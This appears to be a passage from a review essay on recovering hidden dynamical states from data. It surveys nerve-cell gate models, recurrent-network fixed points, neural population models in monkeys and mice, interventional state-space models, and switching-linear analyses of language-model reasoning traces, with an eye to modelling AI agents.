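The zebrafish models could see every unit they had to predict. In a nerve cell, part of the state is hidden. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described the squid's giant nerve fibre in 1952 with an equation for its voltage V and three hidden variables, n, m and h. These "gates" lie between 0 and 1 and determine how easily sodium and potassium currents flow through the membrane. Each gate x moves towards a target that depends on the voltage:

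dx/dt = (x∞(V) − x) / τ(V)

Here x∞ is the target, and the time constant τ sets how quickly the gate approaches it. The gate m is fast, with a time constant of at most half a millisecond, and n and h are much slower.

In *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, Zang, Hao and Cai (2026) tested whether machine learning could rediscover the gates from current and voltage alone. They simulated 2,600 recordings, some under current clamp, where the experimenter sets the current and records the voltage, and others under voltage clamp, where the experimenter sets the voltage and records the current. The models took 15 milliseconds of history and the future command as input, and predicted the response over the next 20 milliseconds, or 1,000 steps. The main models were built on the assumption that the latent variables lie between 0 and 1 and relax towards voltage-dependent targets. They weren't given the number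 of gates, how the gates affect the current, or the true targets and time constants.

The researchers then applied four tests:

1. *Prediction.* The model runs forward without seeing the new measurements, and the analyst compares its output with the recording.
2. *State recovery.* The analyst fits a map, called a chart, from the latent variables and the voltage to the true gates, and checks it on new recordings of familiar kinds.
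3. *Transfer.* The analyst applies the same chart, without refitting it, to kinds of stimulus that the model has never seen, such as voltage ramps.
4. *Agreement of dynamics.* The analyst uses the chart to translate the model's rates of change into rates for the gates, and compares these with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations.

The translation in the last test uses the chain rule. If the chart is r(z, V), where z holds the latent variables, the implied rates are

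(∂r/∂z)(dz/dt) + (∂r/∂V)(dV/dt)

They therefore depend on the chart's slopes as well as its values.

Prediction improved sharply up to three latent variables, and at three, five models trained from different random starts had almost identical errors. The average error was about 15% of the responses' standard deviation under voltage clamp but about 75% under current clamp, where the models got the number of nerve impulses right in only a third of the test windows. State recovery looked excellent, with an average R² of 0.995 over the three gates. (R² is the share of the variation explained. A perfect score is 1, and a negative score is worse than always guessing the average.)

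On new kinds of stimulus, the R² for the gates fell to 0.378, but it rose to 0.81 with five latent variables and 0.84 with six. The clearest results on agreement of dynamics come from voltage clamp, where the models also predicted well. With three latent variables, the charts gave the value of m with an R² of 0.992, but gave its rate of change at the same moments in the same recordings with an R² of only 0.271. The R² for rates of change was no better with six latent variables, at 0.109, although transfer was best with six.

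State recovery is easier than it looks because the gates mostly vary together with the voltage. In the voltage-clamp data, the voltage alone predicts m with an R² of 0.976. One model with a single latent variable averaged an R² of 0.937 across the three gates. This is possible because the gates aren't independent under familiar stimuli. If they were, one latent variable and the voltage generally couldn't determine all three. New stimuli change how the gates vary together, so transfer is a harder test.

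Agreement of dynamics is harder still because small errors in a gate can become large errors in its rate. Under the Hodgkin-Huxley equation, an error of e in a decoded gate produces an error of −e/τ in the rate, where τ is the gate's time constant. An error of 0.01 shifts the rate by 0.002 per millisecond if τ is 5 milliseconds, and by 0.1 per millisecond if τ is 0.1 milliseconds. The model's own dynamics add a further error, which can cancel or reinforce this one, so two charts that decode the gates equally well can imply very different rates.

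The results fit this explanation. With three latent variables, the R² for the rates was about 0.90 for n and 0.74 for h, the slow gates. For m, the implied rates were almost uncorrelated with the true ones in the half of the samples where m reacts fastest. If the same holds for agents, it should be easier to recover the dynamics of a slowly changing variable, such as commitment to a plan, than those of a brief reaction to a surprising tool result.

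Zang and colleagues checked whether correct dynamics could pass such a strict test by transforming the true gates into other variables and running the same analysis on them. They could, with an R² for m's rate of 0.995 after a linear transformation and 0.970 after a nonlinear one. More than one type of model failed the test. The best predictor they audited, a general-purpose sequence model called S4D, reached only 0.406 for m's rate. Their conclusion is limited to the models and charts they tried, and a better chart might narrow the gap.

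The study also repeated the omitted-input experiment with a deep delay autoencoder, which learns sparse equations for latent variables from a history of measurements. One version received the experimenter's command as an input and the other didn't. With three latent variables, both versions decoded the gates about equally well under new stimuli (R² of 0.735 and 0.740). Under voltage clamp, the R² for the gates' rates of change was 0.63 with the command and −0.12 without it. A readable equation can therefore give the wrong rates of change even when its variables decode the right states.

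### Networks with known weights

An artificial recurrent network is closer to an open-weight agent, because researchers have its exact update rule and want a simpler account of what it does. The usual approach looks for fixed points. The analyst holds the input constant at u\* and searches for states h\* that the update rule F leaves almost unchanged, by minimising the squared difference between h and F(h, u\*). Close to a fixed point, the network is approximately linear:

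h(t) − h\* ≈ J (h(t−1) − h\*) + B (u(t) − u\*)

The Jacobian matrix J gives the effect of a small change in each unit on every unit's next value, and B gives the effect of a small change in each input on those values.

A standard example is a network that stores three bits. Each of three input channels occasionally delivers a positive or negative pulse, and the network must output the sign of the last pulse on each. Networks trained on this task usually have eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of signs, arranged like the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points between the corners guide the network's state from one corner to another.

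*Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (Smith, Linderman and Sussillo, 2021) describes two weaknesses of this approach. The search returns a list of fixed points but doesn't identify which one applies to a given state. The linear approximations of the network also become less accurate over many steps, so the researchers could score the standard method only one step ahead.

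Their alternative trains a second network, the expansion network, to map any state to a suitable fixed point. A linear rule then moves the state forward, using the original network's Jacobian at that point. The result is a switching linear model in which nobody has to choose the number of regimes. Training minimises four errors together:

- the original network's error on its task
- the switching model's error on the same task
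- the amount by which the chosen points fail to be fixed
- the distance between the two systems' states

On the memory task, the switching model simulated whole trials of 25 steps with much less error than the standard method made when predicting just one step ahead. In another task, the network had to add up one of two noisy signals and ignore the other. In that task, the fixed points formed a line attractor for each signal, as the researchers expected from earlier work on such networks.

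Training the two systems together can change the network that researchers wanted to explain. The jointly trained memory network had eight marginally stable points, with some eigenvalues very close to 1, instead of stable corners with unstable points between them. The same change happened when joint training started from a network already trained on the task in the usual way. On the adding task, the solution hardly changed. Smith and colleagues suggest that the change might make networks more robust, but anyone who used this method on an agent could end up explaining an agent that differs from the original.

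A transformer's cache keeps growing, so it never returns to an earlier state. Searching for fixed points would therefore require a reduced model or an architecture with a fixed-size state, such as Gated DeltaNet.

### Scoring models fitted only to activity

Neuroscientists can't read the weights of a brain, so they need to know whether methods that see only activity would find this kind of structure. Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2026), in *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*, provide a test, which they first released in 2025 as the *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*. They train networks on five tasks, generate artificial nerve impulses from the networks' activity, fit models to the impulses, and score the models against the original networks. Three of the scores are:

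- *Rate R²*, the accuracy with which the model reconstructs the underlying firing rates
- *State R²*, the share of the variation in the inferred state that a linear function of the true state explains
- *Input R²*, the accuracy of the inputs that the model infers, when it doesn't receive the true ones

A model with a high Rate R² and a low State R² contains features that the original network lacks. *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models* (Sedler, Versteeg and Pandarinath, 2022) found this in models of a chaotic system with three variables. A standard recurrent network needed ten latent variables to match the reconstructions of a neural differential equation with three. Its State R² never rose above 0.69, while the neural differential equation reached 0.94. This is partly because adding units to a recurrent network increases both the number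 of latent variables and the complexity of the rule that governs them, whereas a neural differential equation can have a complex rule for only three variables.

Extra latent variables can also mislead model selection. In one of the toolkit's tasks, a network remembers a signal through the timing of an oscillation. As Versteeg and colleagues gave LFADS more latent variables, its Rate R² rose from 0.68 to 0.77 while its State R² fell from 0.97 to 0.92. An analyst choosing by Rate R² would have picked the models with the least accurate states. The fitted models also wrongly suggested that the network stored its memory in average firing rates rather than in the oscillation's timing.

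Errors in the inferred inputs can be harder to notice. On the three-bit task, LFADS had to infer when the pulses arrived. Some fits produced activity almost identical to the true network's but had none of the expected fixed points. Their inferred inputs resembled the stored memory instead of the pulses, so the model's own dynamics didn't have to store it. Penalising large inferred inputs could correct this, but the researchers needed the true inputs to find the right penalty. A model of an agent can avoid this error by using the logged tool results as inputs.

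Supplying a model with the true inputs can hide errors in its dynamics. In the task that most resembles an agent's, the network being modeled controls a simulated arm and receives feedback about the arm's position and muscles. Even a linear model, which had failed on simpler tasks, seemed to capture the network's activity. All the models had received the true feedback, which already reflected the network's own actions, so they could reproduce much of the activity without having the right internal dynamics. The same could happen when a model of an agent is given the recorded tool results from the agent's rollouts.

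Some of the toolkit's scores can be computed without ground truth, and researchers could adapt them to agents. Cycle-consistency checks whether the model's latent state can be recovered from its predicted activity. If it can't, some of the latent state has no effect on the predictions and may be invented. Across 35 models of the three-bit network, cycle-consistency closely tracked State R². However, it can miss invented features that change the predictions only slightly. The toolkit also has no comparable score for inferred inputs.

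Fitted models can get even decay rates wrong, although these shouldn't depend on which variables an analyst uses. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark extended to Neural ODE Models of Perceptual Decision-Making*, a 2025 Princeton thesis, found that models can fit a network's activity without preserving its characteristic timescales.

### What recovery required

Good prediction shows that a model has captured a relationship that held under the recorded conditions. The zebrafish results show that success on test data from those conditions is little evidence that the model will hold under others. Testing under new conditions is much more informative, but it can still miss errors. The nerve-cell models with six latent variables decoded the gates fairly well under new stimuli but implied the wrong rates for m. A correct model can also predict badly, as the true zebrafish circuit did when its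 inputs were missing.

The clearest recoveries depended on knowledge that the activity alone didn't supply. An AI researcher has some of it for free:

| Knowledge | Evidence that it helped | Available for an open-weight agent? |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | Essential for the zebrafish, and for correct rates in the autoencoder comparison | Yes, but as text, while the zebrafish models received eight visual signals already in numerical form |
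| Which connections exist and which units have memory | Together with the other hints, these repaired the zebrafish model | Yes for the network itself, no for the variables of a reduced model |
| The general form of the rule | Little: S4D did without it in the nerve-cell study and decoded the gates at least as well | No |
| The number of latent variables | Three gave the most accurate states for the chaotic systems | No |

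The wiring rules out less in an AI agent than it did in the zebrafish, even though it looks like the AI researcher's greatest advantage. Of the 1,296 possible connections among the fish's 36 units, the hints excluded 44% in the middle group alone. In an ordinary transformer, information can pass from every earlier token to every later one, so a plan formed at the first turn could directly affect any later turn. Researchers can use the weights to calculate how strong such an effect is in a particular episode, but the weights aren't already divided into separate units for "commitment" and "surprise".

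The exact update rule is more useful because it lets researchers check whether the fitted dynamics match the agent's, even when they don't know a true equation for the reduced variables. They can run the real agent for one turn from a known internal state, compute the new values of the reduced variables, and compare them with the fitted rule's prediction. This takes repeated runs from the same state because the agent samples its tokens at random. The same test works after researchers replace a tool result or alter the internal state.

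The exact rule does not help with state recovery in this way. Zang and colleagues could compare their latent variables with the true gates, but an agent has no agreed list of hidden variables. A researcher who wants to call a latent variable "commitment" has to define and measure commitment independently of that variable.

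## Brain recordings and brain interventions

Nobody knows the true equations of a brain, so neuroscientists can't check a fitted model against them. They can check whether the model predicts data left out of the fit, such as an animal's movements or the activity of other neurons. They can also change neural activity directly and see whether the brain responds as the model predicts. Most published evidence comes from recordings alone. It shows that simple patterns are easy to find in brain activity, but it has rarely established what produces them.

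### LFADS on reaching monkeys

*Inferring single-trial neural population dynamics using sequential auto-encoders* (Pandarinath, O'Shea et al., 2018) applied LFADS to recordings of 202 neurons in a monkey's motor cortex and premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements. The monkey made about 2,300 reaches of 108 types, some straight and some curved. LFADS received the nerve impulses but no information about the hand. A linear decoder then estimated the hand's velocity from the firing rates LFADS inferred, with an R² of 0.90. The same decoder reached 0.66 with smoothed impulses and 0.69 with a standard method that assumes a few smoothly varying factors. LFADS with only 25 to 50 neurons did better than the other methods with all 202.

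This is good evidence that a few shared factors carry the information about the movement, but weaker evidence about the rule that governs those factors, because LFADS uses data from the whole trial and its advantage could come partly from removing noise well.

In a harder test, the researchers checked whether the rule worked for new movements. They divided the reaches into 19 groups by target direction and trained 19 models, each with a different group left out. The models reproduced the activity for the missing directions with the same rotating pattern as for the others. This still wasn't a forecast, for the same reason.

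Pandarinath and colleagues also fitted one model to 44 sessions spread over 162 days, with different neurons in each session. Each session had its own map from neurons to factors, but all sessions shared one rule. The shared model's factors predicted hand movement better than factors from models fitted to each session separately, with an R² that was 0.22 higher on average. An analyst of AI agents would similarly hope to find one rule that fits many episodes better than a separate rule for each.

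In another experiment, the monkey moved a cursor towards a target, and on a quarter of the trials the cursor jumped sideways. LFADS was given no information about the jumps, but it inferred different outside inputs for left jumps, right jumps and undisturbed trials, at about the right time. The paper warns against drawing strong conclusions from the exact shape or timing of these inputs. It also says reconstruction is a poor measure of how well a model captures the dynamics, since a model with enough inferred inputs could copy the recording.

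### Rotations in motor cortex

The Simons Foundation (2020) traces the idea that the motor cortex works as a dynamical system back to at least 1992, but it was hard to test until researchers could record many neurons together. The older view was that each neuron's firing rate represents some feature of the movement, such as the hand's velocity. On the dynamical view, the firing rates r follow

dr/dt = f(r) + u

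where u is input from outside the area. Activity before the movement sets the starting state, and the rule f produces most of what follows.

In 2012, Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues, in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, reported that the state rotates during a reach. Their data came from four monkeys and included 469 neurons that they had recorded with single electrodes, plus 364 units from implanted arrays. They averaged the activity over repeated reaches of the same type, kept six principal components, and fitted a linear rule that allows only rotation. In one plane, such a rule is

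dx₁/dt = −ωx₂

dx₂/dt = ωx₁

The state then circles the origin at a constant distance and a rate of ω radians per second. This method, jPCA, finds the planes in which the rotation is fastest.

The first plane accounted for 28% of the variation on average, and all the planes with rotations together accounted for 50–70%. The state rotated in the same direction for every type of reach, even when the hand moved in opposite directions. The starting state differed between types of reach, and the rest of the path followed fairly predictably from it.

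Churchland and colleagues also tested a prediction on which the two views differ. If neurons represent velocity, their activity should unfold faster when the hand moves faster. Instead, the rotations in fast reaches were larger but slightly slower, at 8.8 radians per second against 9.8 for slow reaches in one monkey and 12.2 against 13.5 in another. In a simulation, two rotations at fixed frequencies were enough to reproduce the activity of a shoulder muscle, with correlations of at least 0.97.

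The circuit that produces the rotation might lie entirely within the motor cortex, or it might run through the spinal cord and other parts of the brain. Feedback from the moving arm couldn't explain the first 150 milliseconds or so of the rotation, because the hand had not yet moved.

Others objected that rotations can appear without an oscillating circuit. The neurons only need to peak in the same order every time, as with the time-shifted signals described earlier. Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation*, found such an order in one of the original data sets, across 218 neurons and 108 types of reach. They then simulated 218 neurons that each produced a single bump of activity, one millisecond after the previous neuron. The height of each bump was random, so the neurons carried no information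 about movement. jPCA still found circles in these data as long as the sequence started at different times for different reach types, but found none when all the neurons peaked together.

This weakens the case for an oscillator, but it doesn't show that the motor cortex lacks dynamics. Something has to make the neurons fire in sequence. It could be a chain in which each neuron excites the next, which is also a dynamical system, or an outside signal that reaches the neurons with different delays. We can't tell which from a circle in a plot, because both can produce one. The problem extends beyond movement. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* documents the use of jPCA on visual, auditory and prefrontal cortex, and on tasks such as estimating time intervals.

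Sensory feedback is another possible cause of rotations in neural activity. Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021), in *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, trained artificial networks to hold a simulated arm still when something pushed it. The networks received feedback from the arm after a delay of 50 milliseconds. Their activity rotated, even in networks without recurrent connections, which cannot sustain a pattern internally, because the feedback itself rotates. As an arm swings back after a push, its position and velocity trace a loop, like a pendulum's. In monkeys doing similar tasks, the researchers found rotations in the motor cortex and also in the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and the position of the body.

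One reply to these objections is to compare the monkeys' recordings with artificial data that have the same covariances, and so are about as smooth and as strongly correlated across neurons. When Kalidindi and colleagues did this, a rule that allows only rotation explained 41% of the variation in the motor cortex's rates of change, significantly more than in the artificial data. So the rotations are more than a by-product of smoothness. But their simulated network passed the same test, and activity in networks of that type can rotate because of feedback alone, so passing the test doesn't establish where the rotations come from.

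Another reply is that rotations don't appear everywhere. They are largely absent during reaching from the supplementary motor area, a region near the motor cortex. *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp* found them weak or absent in the motor cortex itself when monkeys grasped objects. If the analysis produced rotations from any recording of moving animals, it should have produced them in both cases.

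Interventions in mice have revealed more about the cause. Switching off the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, disrupts both motor cortical activity and the limb's movement at any stage of a reach. If the cortex generated the whole pattern from its starting state, it wouldn't need this input once the movement was under way. Experimenters have also forced the mouse motor cortex into an abnormal state, which kept the reach from starting. When they released it, the cortex either failed to produce the reaching pattern or produced it immediately, without first returning to its usual starting state. Outside input probably determined which of these happened.

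During a reach, the state of the motor cortex turns in a consistent direction from a starting point that depends on the movement. This description has held up, but the most popular explanation for it, that the motor cortex generates the pattern largely on its own, has not. Recordings seemed to support this explanation for years because a fitted rule can absorb the effect of any input that changes in a regular way.

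### A line attractor for aggression

The strongest success began with a puzzle about fighting in mice. Male mice attack when experimenters activate certain neurons in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that controls innate behaviour, and stop when experimenters silence the same neurons. Yet very few of these neurons are active specifically during attacks.

In *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) looked for the answer in the neurons' combined activity. They used films from miniature head-mounted microscopes, which detect a protein that glows when a neuron is active. They fitted a recurrent switching linear model, in which the regime can depend on the state, to the recordings from each of six mice. The models had seven or eight latent variables and three or four regimes.

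Most attacks fell within one regime, in which one variable had a time constant of more than 100 seconds, far longer than any other. It loses about 1% of its value per second, so it adds up its inputs almost perfectly, and the paper calls the line attractor approximate. This slow variable accounted for 19.5% of the variation in activity, and about a fifth of the neurons contributed to it.

The variable rose as the fight escalated. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.30 while the mouse sniffed an intruder, 0.66 while the mouse mounted the intruder to assert dominance, and 0.82 during attacks. It also stayed high between attacks. A typical attack lasted five seconds and the regime lasted about 80 seconds, so the variable looked more like a lasting mood than a signal to attack.

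Three further results made this more convincing. Among 14 mice, those with longer time constants spent more of their time attacking (r² = 0.77). The same analysis found no slow variable in the medial preoptic area, a part of the hypothalamus involved in mating, so the method doesn't find line attractors in everything. The activity also recovered from a natural disturbance: when the experimenters removed one intruder and introduced another 30 to 60 seconds later, it jumped away from the line and then returned to nearly the same point on it.

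A slow input from elsewhere, such as a lingering smell or a gradual build-up in another brain region, could still have sustained the activity. The models included the distance and angle between the two mice as inputs, and leaving these out gave similar time constants, but other inputs were not measured. Nair and colleagues said that a definitive test would require changing the neurons' activity directly.

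### Pushing the state along the line and off it

Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), members of the same group, carried out that test in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*. The laser equipment for activating chosen neurons requires the mouse's head to stay still, and a mouse with a fixed head can't fight, so they had mice watch other mice fight instead. Watching produced a similar slow variable, and about 70% of the neurons that contributed to it also contributed during real fights.

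For each of nine watching mice, the researchers fitted a switching model with two latent variables. One changed slowly, and the other changed quickly when an intruder arrived. The fit took 15 to 20 minutes, so they could use it in the same session to choose targets. They picked five neurons that contributed strongly to one of the variables and responded to the laser. Then they removed the other mice and, with the watching mouse in complete darkness, stimulated the five neurons for two seconds at a time, with 20 seconds between pulses.

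The two variables should respond differently to repeated pulses. Suppose the slow one has a time constant of 100 seconds, so 82% of a pulse's effect remains when the next pulse arrives 20 seconds later. If every pulse adds one unit, the variable should stand at 0.8 just before the second pulse, 1.5 before the third and 2.0 before the fourth. A variable with a time constant of five seconds would keep only 2% of each pulse's effect and return almost to baseline every time.

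| Neurons stimulated | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five that contribute to the slow variable | Pulses add up | Activity rose with successive pulses and stayed above baseline between them (8 mice) |
| Five that contribute to the fast variable | Each pulse fades | Activity returned to baseline between pulses (7 mice) |
| Fast neurons, after slow ones had moved the state along the line | The state returns to its new position | It did, and did not return to the original baseline |
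| Randomly chosen neurons that contribute to neither | No effect on either variable | None |

The third row is the strongest evidence for a line attractor. The state stayed wherever the earlier pulses had left it, as a line attractor requires, whereas a system with one resting point would have returned to that point after any push. A lingering smell or the sight of a fight couldn't have caused this, because the other mice had gone and the experimenters chose when to deliver the pulses.

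The model's quantitative predictions were also roughly right. Vinograd and colleagues gave it the same pulses the mice received, and its slow variable accumulated them in a similar way. They report that it accounted for about 85% of the variation in the stimulation experiments. But in the mice the accumulation levelled off after the third pulse, so the line has an end. The simple rule in the example would miss this, because it would keep rising towards 4.5 units.

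Individual neurons, rather than a network, might have sustained the activity. To check, the researchers looked only at slow neurons that they had not stimulated and that were more than 50 micrometres from any stimulated neuron. These also accumulated the pulses. Stimulating neurons one at a time showed that about 36% of the influences between slow neurons were stronger than the strongest influence of a slow neuron on a fast one. In the eight mice with these measurements, stronger influences among the slow neurons correlated with a longer time constant in the model fitted during watching (r² = 0.87). Qian and colleagues showed that a long one-way chain of neurons can be mistaken for a line attractor, but such a chain would not obviously produce this dense mutual influence.

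The fitted model correctly described the persistence of the neurons' activity but did not include its probable cause. In the researchers' simulations, networks with chemical signals lasting around 20 seconds could match the measured time constants, while networks with ordinary fast connections could not. The fitted model had no variables for those signals.

The experiment also did not show that position on the line controls aggression, because stimulating five neurons caused no obvious change in the mouse's behaviour. Earlier work provides less direct evidence for a role in behaviour. As the wider group of neurons was activated with increasing intensity, the mice progressed from sniffing to mounting to attacking, in the same order as along the line.

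### Models fitted to stimulation data

The hypothalamus study fitted its model to ordinary activity and used stimulation only to test it. Interventions can also be included in the data used for fitting, where they can remove the ambiguity about which variables to use.

In the earlier example, ordinary records could not decide between two descriptions of an agent. One used commitment x₁ and surprise x₂, and the other used z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₂. Now suppose that a researcher can set surprise to a chosen value c, whatever it was before:

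x₁(t+1) = 0.9 x₁(t)

x₂(t+1) = c

In the other analyst's variables, this gives z₁(t+1) = 0.9 x₁(t) + c and z₂(t+1) = c. The intervention sets z₂ outright but only partly determines z₁, which still depends on the previous commitment. In the second version, then, the intervention does more than set variables. If the researcher knows that every intervention works only by setting variables outright, only the first version fits.

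Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, prove this for a broad class of systems. Their models have the form

x(t+1) = m(t) ⊙ g(x(t)) + B u(t) + noise

where g is the rule, u is the stimulation and B determines which latent variables it reaches. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. An entry of m is 0 if the stimulation sets that variable and 1 otherwise, so a variable that the stimulation sets loses its link to the past. The data then determine the latent variables up to their order, scale and zero point, on these main conditions:

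- different latent states never give the same noiseless observation
- the noise in the state is Gaussian, with the same covariance throughout
- the rule is smooth, and near at least one state it keeps small differences distinct
- the state can reach every region of its space, with and without interventions
- for every pair of variables, some intervention sets one of them and not the other

The last condition requires few interventions, because each one may set several variables at once. For example, four well-chosen interventions are enough to separate ten variables.

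The theorem assumes unlimited data, so Tolle and colleagues used simulations to see what helps in practice. One of their systems had two attractors, like the example in the methods section. The models recovered its latent states hardly better than chance with no interventions, and almost perfectly with about 600. Varying the strength of the pulses helped more than varying their timing. Even in the runs that failed, the models reconstructed the observations almost perfectly, whereas the accuracy of their rollouts closely followed the accuracy of the latent states.

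They also applied the method to real recordings, and the results help show whether models of brain activity need to be nonlinear. In 14 sessions with one macaque, experimenters had recorded from 96 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex and stimulated at 12 sites. The researchers inferred the initial state from activity before the stimulation, then ran the linear and nonlinear models forward without further measurements. The nonlinear model outperformed the linear one mainly on trials with stimulation.

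The system dx/dt = 2x − 0.5x³, which has attractors at 2 and −2, shows why this might happen. Near 2, it behaves almost the same as the linear rule dx/dt = −4(x − 2). At x = 1.9, the two rates differ by about 8%. If a pulse pushes x to −0.5, the linear rule predicts a return to 2, but the system goes to −2. A linear model can therefore describe undisturbed activity very well and still mispredict the response to a large push.

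Kujur and Monfared (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Reconstruction of High-Dimensional Neural Dynamics*, show how well a linear model can reconstruct neural recordings made without any intervention. They fitted a version of dynamic mode decomposition to electrical recordings from one subject's hippocampus, a region important for memory, and applied it unchanged to three others. The reconstructions correlated with the true recordings at 0.95 or higher. However, each state in their method is a window of recent measurements, and successive windows overlap, so the present state already contains part of the next one. This makes one-step prediction easier. High correlations of this kind provide little evidence of how the hippocampus would respond to stimulation.

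The clearest difference between linear and nonlinear models appeared in brain recordings from a person with epilepsy. Doctors had stimulated 50 sites in the patient's brain while recording from 99 channels. Tolle and colleagues left one site out of the training data and used its location to predict how the brain would respond to stimulation there. The correlation between the rollouts and the recorded response was 0.71 for the nonlinear model and 0.37 for the linear one. The test was small, with only ten trials, and the site was only 3.5 millimetres from one in the training data. The theorem also doesn't cover sites the model has never seen.

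The theorem's guarantee for real brains also depends on whether electrical stimulation overrides a variable's past or only adds to what was already there. Simulations suggest that the method tolerates some departure from a full override. But the true latent variables in a brain are unknown, so the recovered ones can't be checked against them, and the results on real recordings support the models' predictions more than they support the recovered variables.

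### What made the tests possible

Few of these models have been tested with an intervention that could have refuted them. The line attractor passed such a test. Experiments on the thalamus contradicted the idea that the motor cortex produces its rotations alone. The interventional models predicted responses to new stimulation with some success, but only in one macaque and one patient. Three cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and failed attempts are less likely to be published.

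In the hypothalamus test, the researchers could read off which five neurons to stimulate because their model linked each latent variable to the recorded neurons through a table of weights. This would have been less direct for the internal state of LFADS, since the units in its recurrent network don't correspond to recorded neurons. Pandarinath and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions about the biological network from the structure of the LFADS network. For an agent, a linear link between latent variables and the residual stream would make it similarly easy to work out what to change.

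Making the change is much easier in an agent than in a brain. The laser could miss, hit neighbouring cells or fail to excite its target. In an open-weight model, a researcher can overwrite any number exactly. Overwriting is the kind of intervention the identifiability theorem requires, if the overwritten numbers correspond to whole latent variables.

Outside influence is harder to remove for an agent than for a mouse. The experimenters could take away the fighting mice and leave the observer in the dark, but an agent's context still contains the events that led to its present state. If a researcher reduces an agent's commitment to a plan and the commitment recovers by the next turn, the agent may have worked out the plan again from its earlier messages. To rule this out, the researcher would have to repeat the intervention after removing the plan from both the transcript and the key-value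 cache.

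## Models fitted to language-model reasoning

The published work closest to identifying an agent's dynamics studies language models that reason without tools. Researchers typically record one vector per sentence of written reasoning and fit a rule that predicts each sentence's vector from the previous one. Because there are no tool results to account for, this work avoids the hardest part of modelling an agent.

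### Regimes in written reasoning

Harrasse and colleagues asked whether training a model to reason changes its internal dynamics. They compared four base models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to versions tuned to write out long reasoning. They tested the models on three sets of maths problems (GSM8K, SVAMP and MATH-500) and on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects.

The researchers compressed the residual-stream vectors with CEBRA, a method from neuroscience that trains an encoder by contrast. For each sentence's embedding z, training picks another embedding z⁺ that should be close to it and several embeddings z⁻ that should be far away, then minimises

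−log [ exp(z·z⁺/τ) / (exp(z·z⁺/τ) + Σ exp(z·z⁻/τ)) ]

The dot product z·z⁺ is large when two embeddings point the same way, and the constant τ sets how sharply training separates embeddings. Here z⁺ came from a neighbouring sentence and the z⁻ from distant sentences or other problems. The researchers then fitted a switching linear model to the embeddings by expectation-maximization and chose the number of regimes with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC).

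These are the averages over the four benchmarks, with the base model first and the tuned model second:

| Model | Effective number of regimes | Persistence | Transition score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 |

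The effective number of regimes gives less weight to rare regimes. Persistence is the share of steps on which the regime stays the same. The transition score measures how far the switching probabilities are from uniform.

Only the transition score rises clearly in every pair, and Harrasse and colleagues treat it as their most consistent evidence that tuning reorganises the dynamics. But the score depends almost entirely on the number of regimes and how long they last. If a system with K regimes stays put with probability p and otherwise moves to each other regime equally often, its score is p − 1/K. For the tuned 14-billion-parameter model, this gives 0.77 − 1/5.8 = 0.60, and the reported score is 0.58. The formula matches all eight averages to within 0.02. The scores therefore rise because there are more regimes or because regimes last longer, and they provide almost no evidence of a richer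 pattern in the order of regimes.

The number of regimes is also hard to interpret, because BIC tends to select more regimes when it has more data, and tuned models usually write longer traces. None of the study's main controls equalises the amount of text.

It is also unclear whether tuning makes regimes last longer, although the paper's title describes them as persistent. The best evidence that it does comes from 1,116 GSM8K problems that both 14-billion-parameter models solved. With five regimes for each model, the base model stayed in one regime for an average of 2.9 sentences at a time, and the tuned model for 8.7.

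A theorem in the same paper suggests another explanation for this difference. Suppose a regime continues with probability 0.8. An analyst can replace it with two identical copies, one of which is picked at random at every step. The predictions stay the same, but each copy continues with probability only 0.4. Persistence therefore becomes unidentifiable once a model has more regimes than it needs. On GSM8K, selection by BIC had produced an effective 3.6 regimes for the base model and 6.6 for the tuned model, so fixing both at five could have lowered the base model's persistence and raised the tuned model's. With the number selected by BIC, the base model was more persistent, at 0.81 against 0.75. Persistence also fell during training when Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned Llama themselves on 100,000 reasoning traces.

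### How much the encoder contributes

CEBRA's training pulls neighbouring sentences together, which could produce persistence by itself. To test this, the researchers replaced the neighbours with random non-adjacent sentences from the same trace. On GSM8K, persistence dropped from 0.74 to 0.50 for the base 14-billion-parameter model and from 0.82 to 0.76 for the tuned one, so some of the persistence had come from the encoder. The tuned models still scored higher in all 12 settings, but the researchers again fixed the number of regimes at five.

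Both versions of the training also pull sentences about the same problem together and push sentences about different problems apart. A regime could therefore partly represent a type of problem, and a trace could look persistent because it stayed on topic. This can't be the whole explanation, because the regimes also follow stages of reasoning within a trace.

Harrasse and colleagues found similar switching probabilities on different benchmarks when they used an encoder trained only on GSM8K. Three of the benchmarks had pairwise similarities of at least 0.85, out of a maximum of 1. But if every regime in two systems continues with probability p, their similarity on this measure can't be lower than p, even if the two systems always switch from the same regime to different ones. With p near 0.8, a similarity of 0.85 is not very surprising.

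The paper also derives a condition for CEBRA to predict better than principal component analysis. The derivation compares upper bounds on the two methods' errors, and the method with the smaller upper bound can still have the larger error. The tuned models met the condition in 16 of 24 cases and the base models in 4 of 16.

### Prediction and the Markov test

On the two sets of maths word problems, the switching models explained 45–65% of the variation in the next embedding for base models and 24–48% for tuned models. These figures apply only to the embedding, and an encoder can discard parts of the residual stream that are hard to predict.

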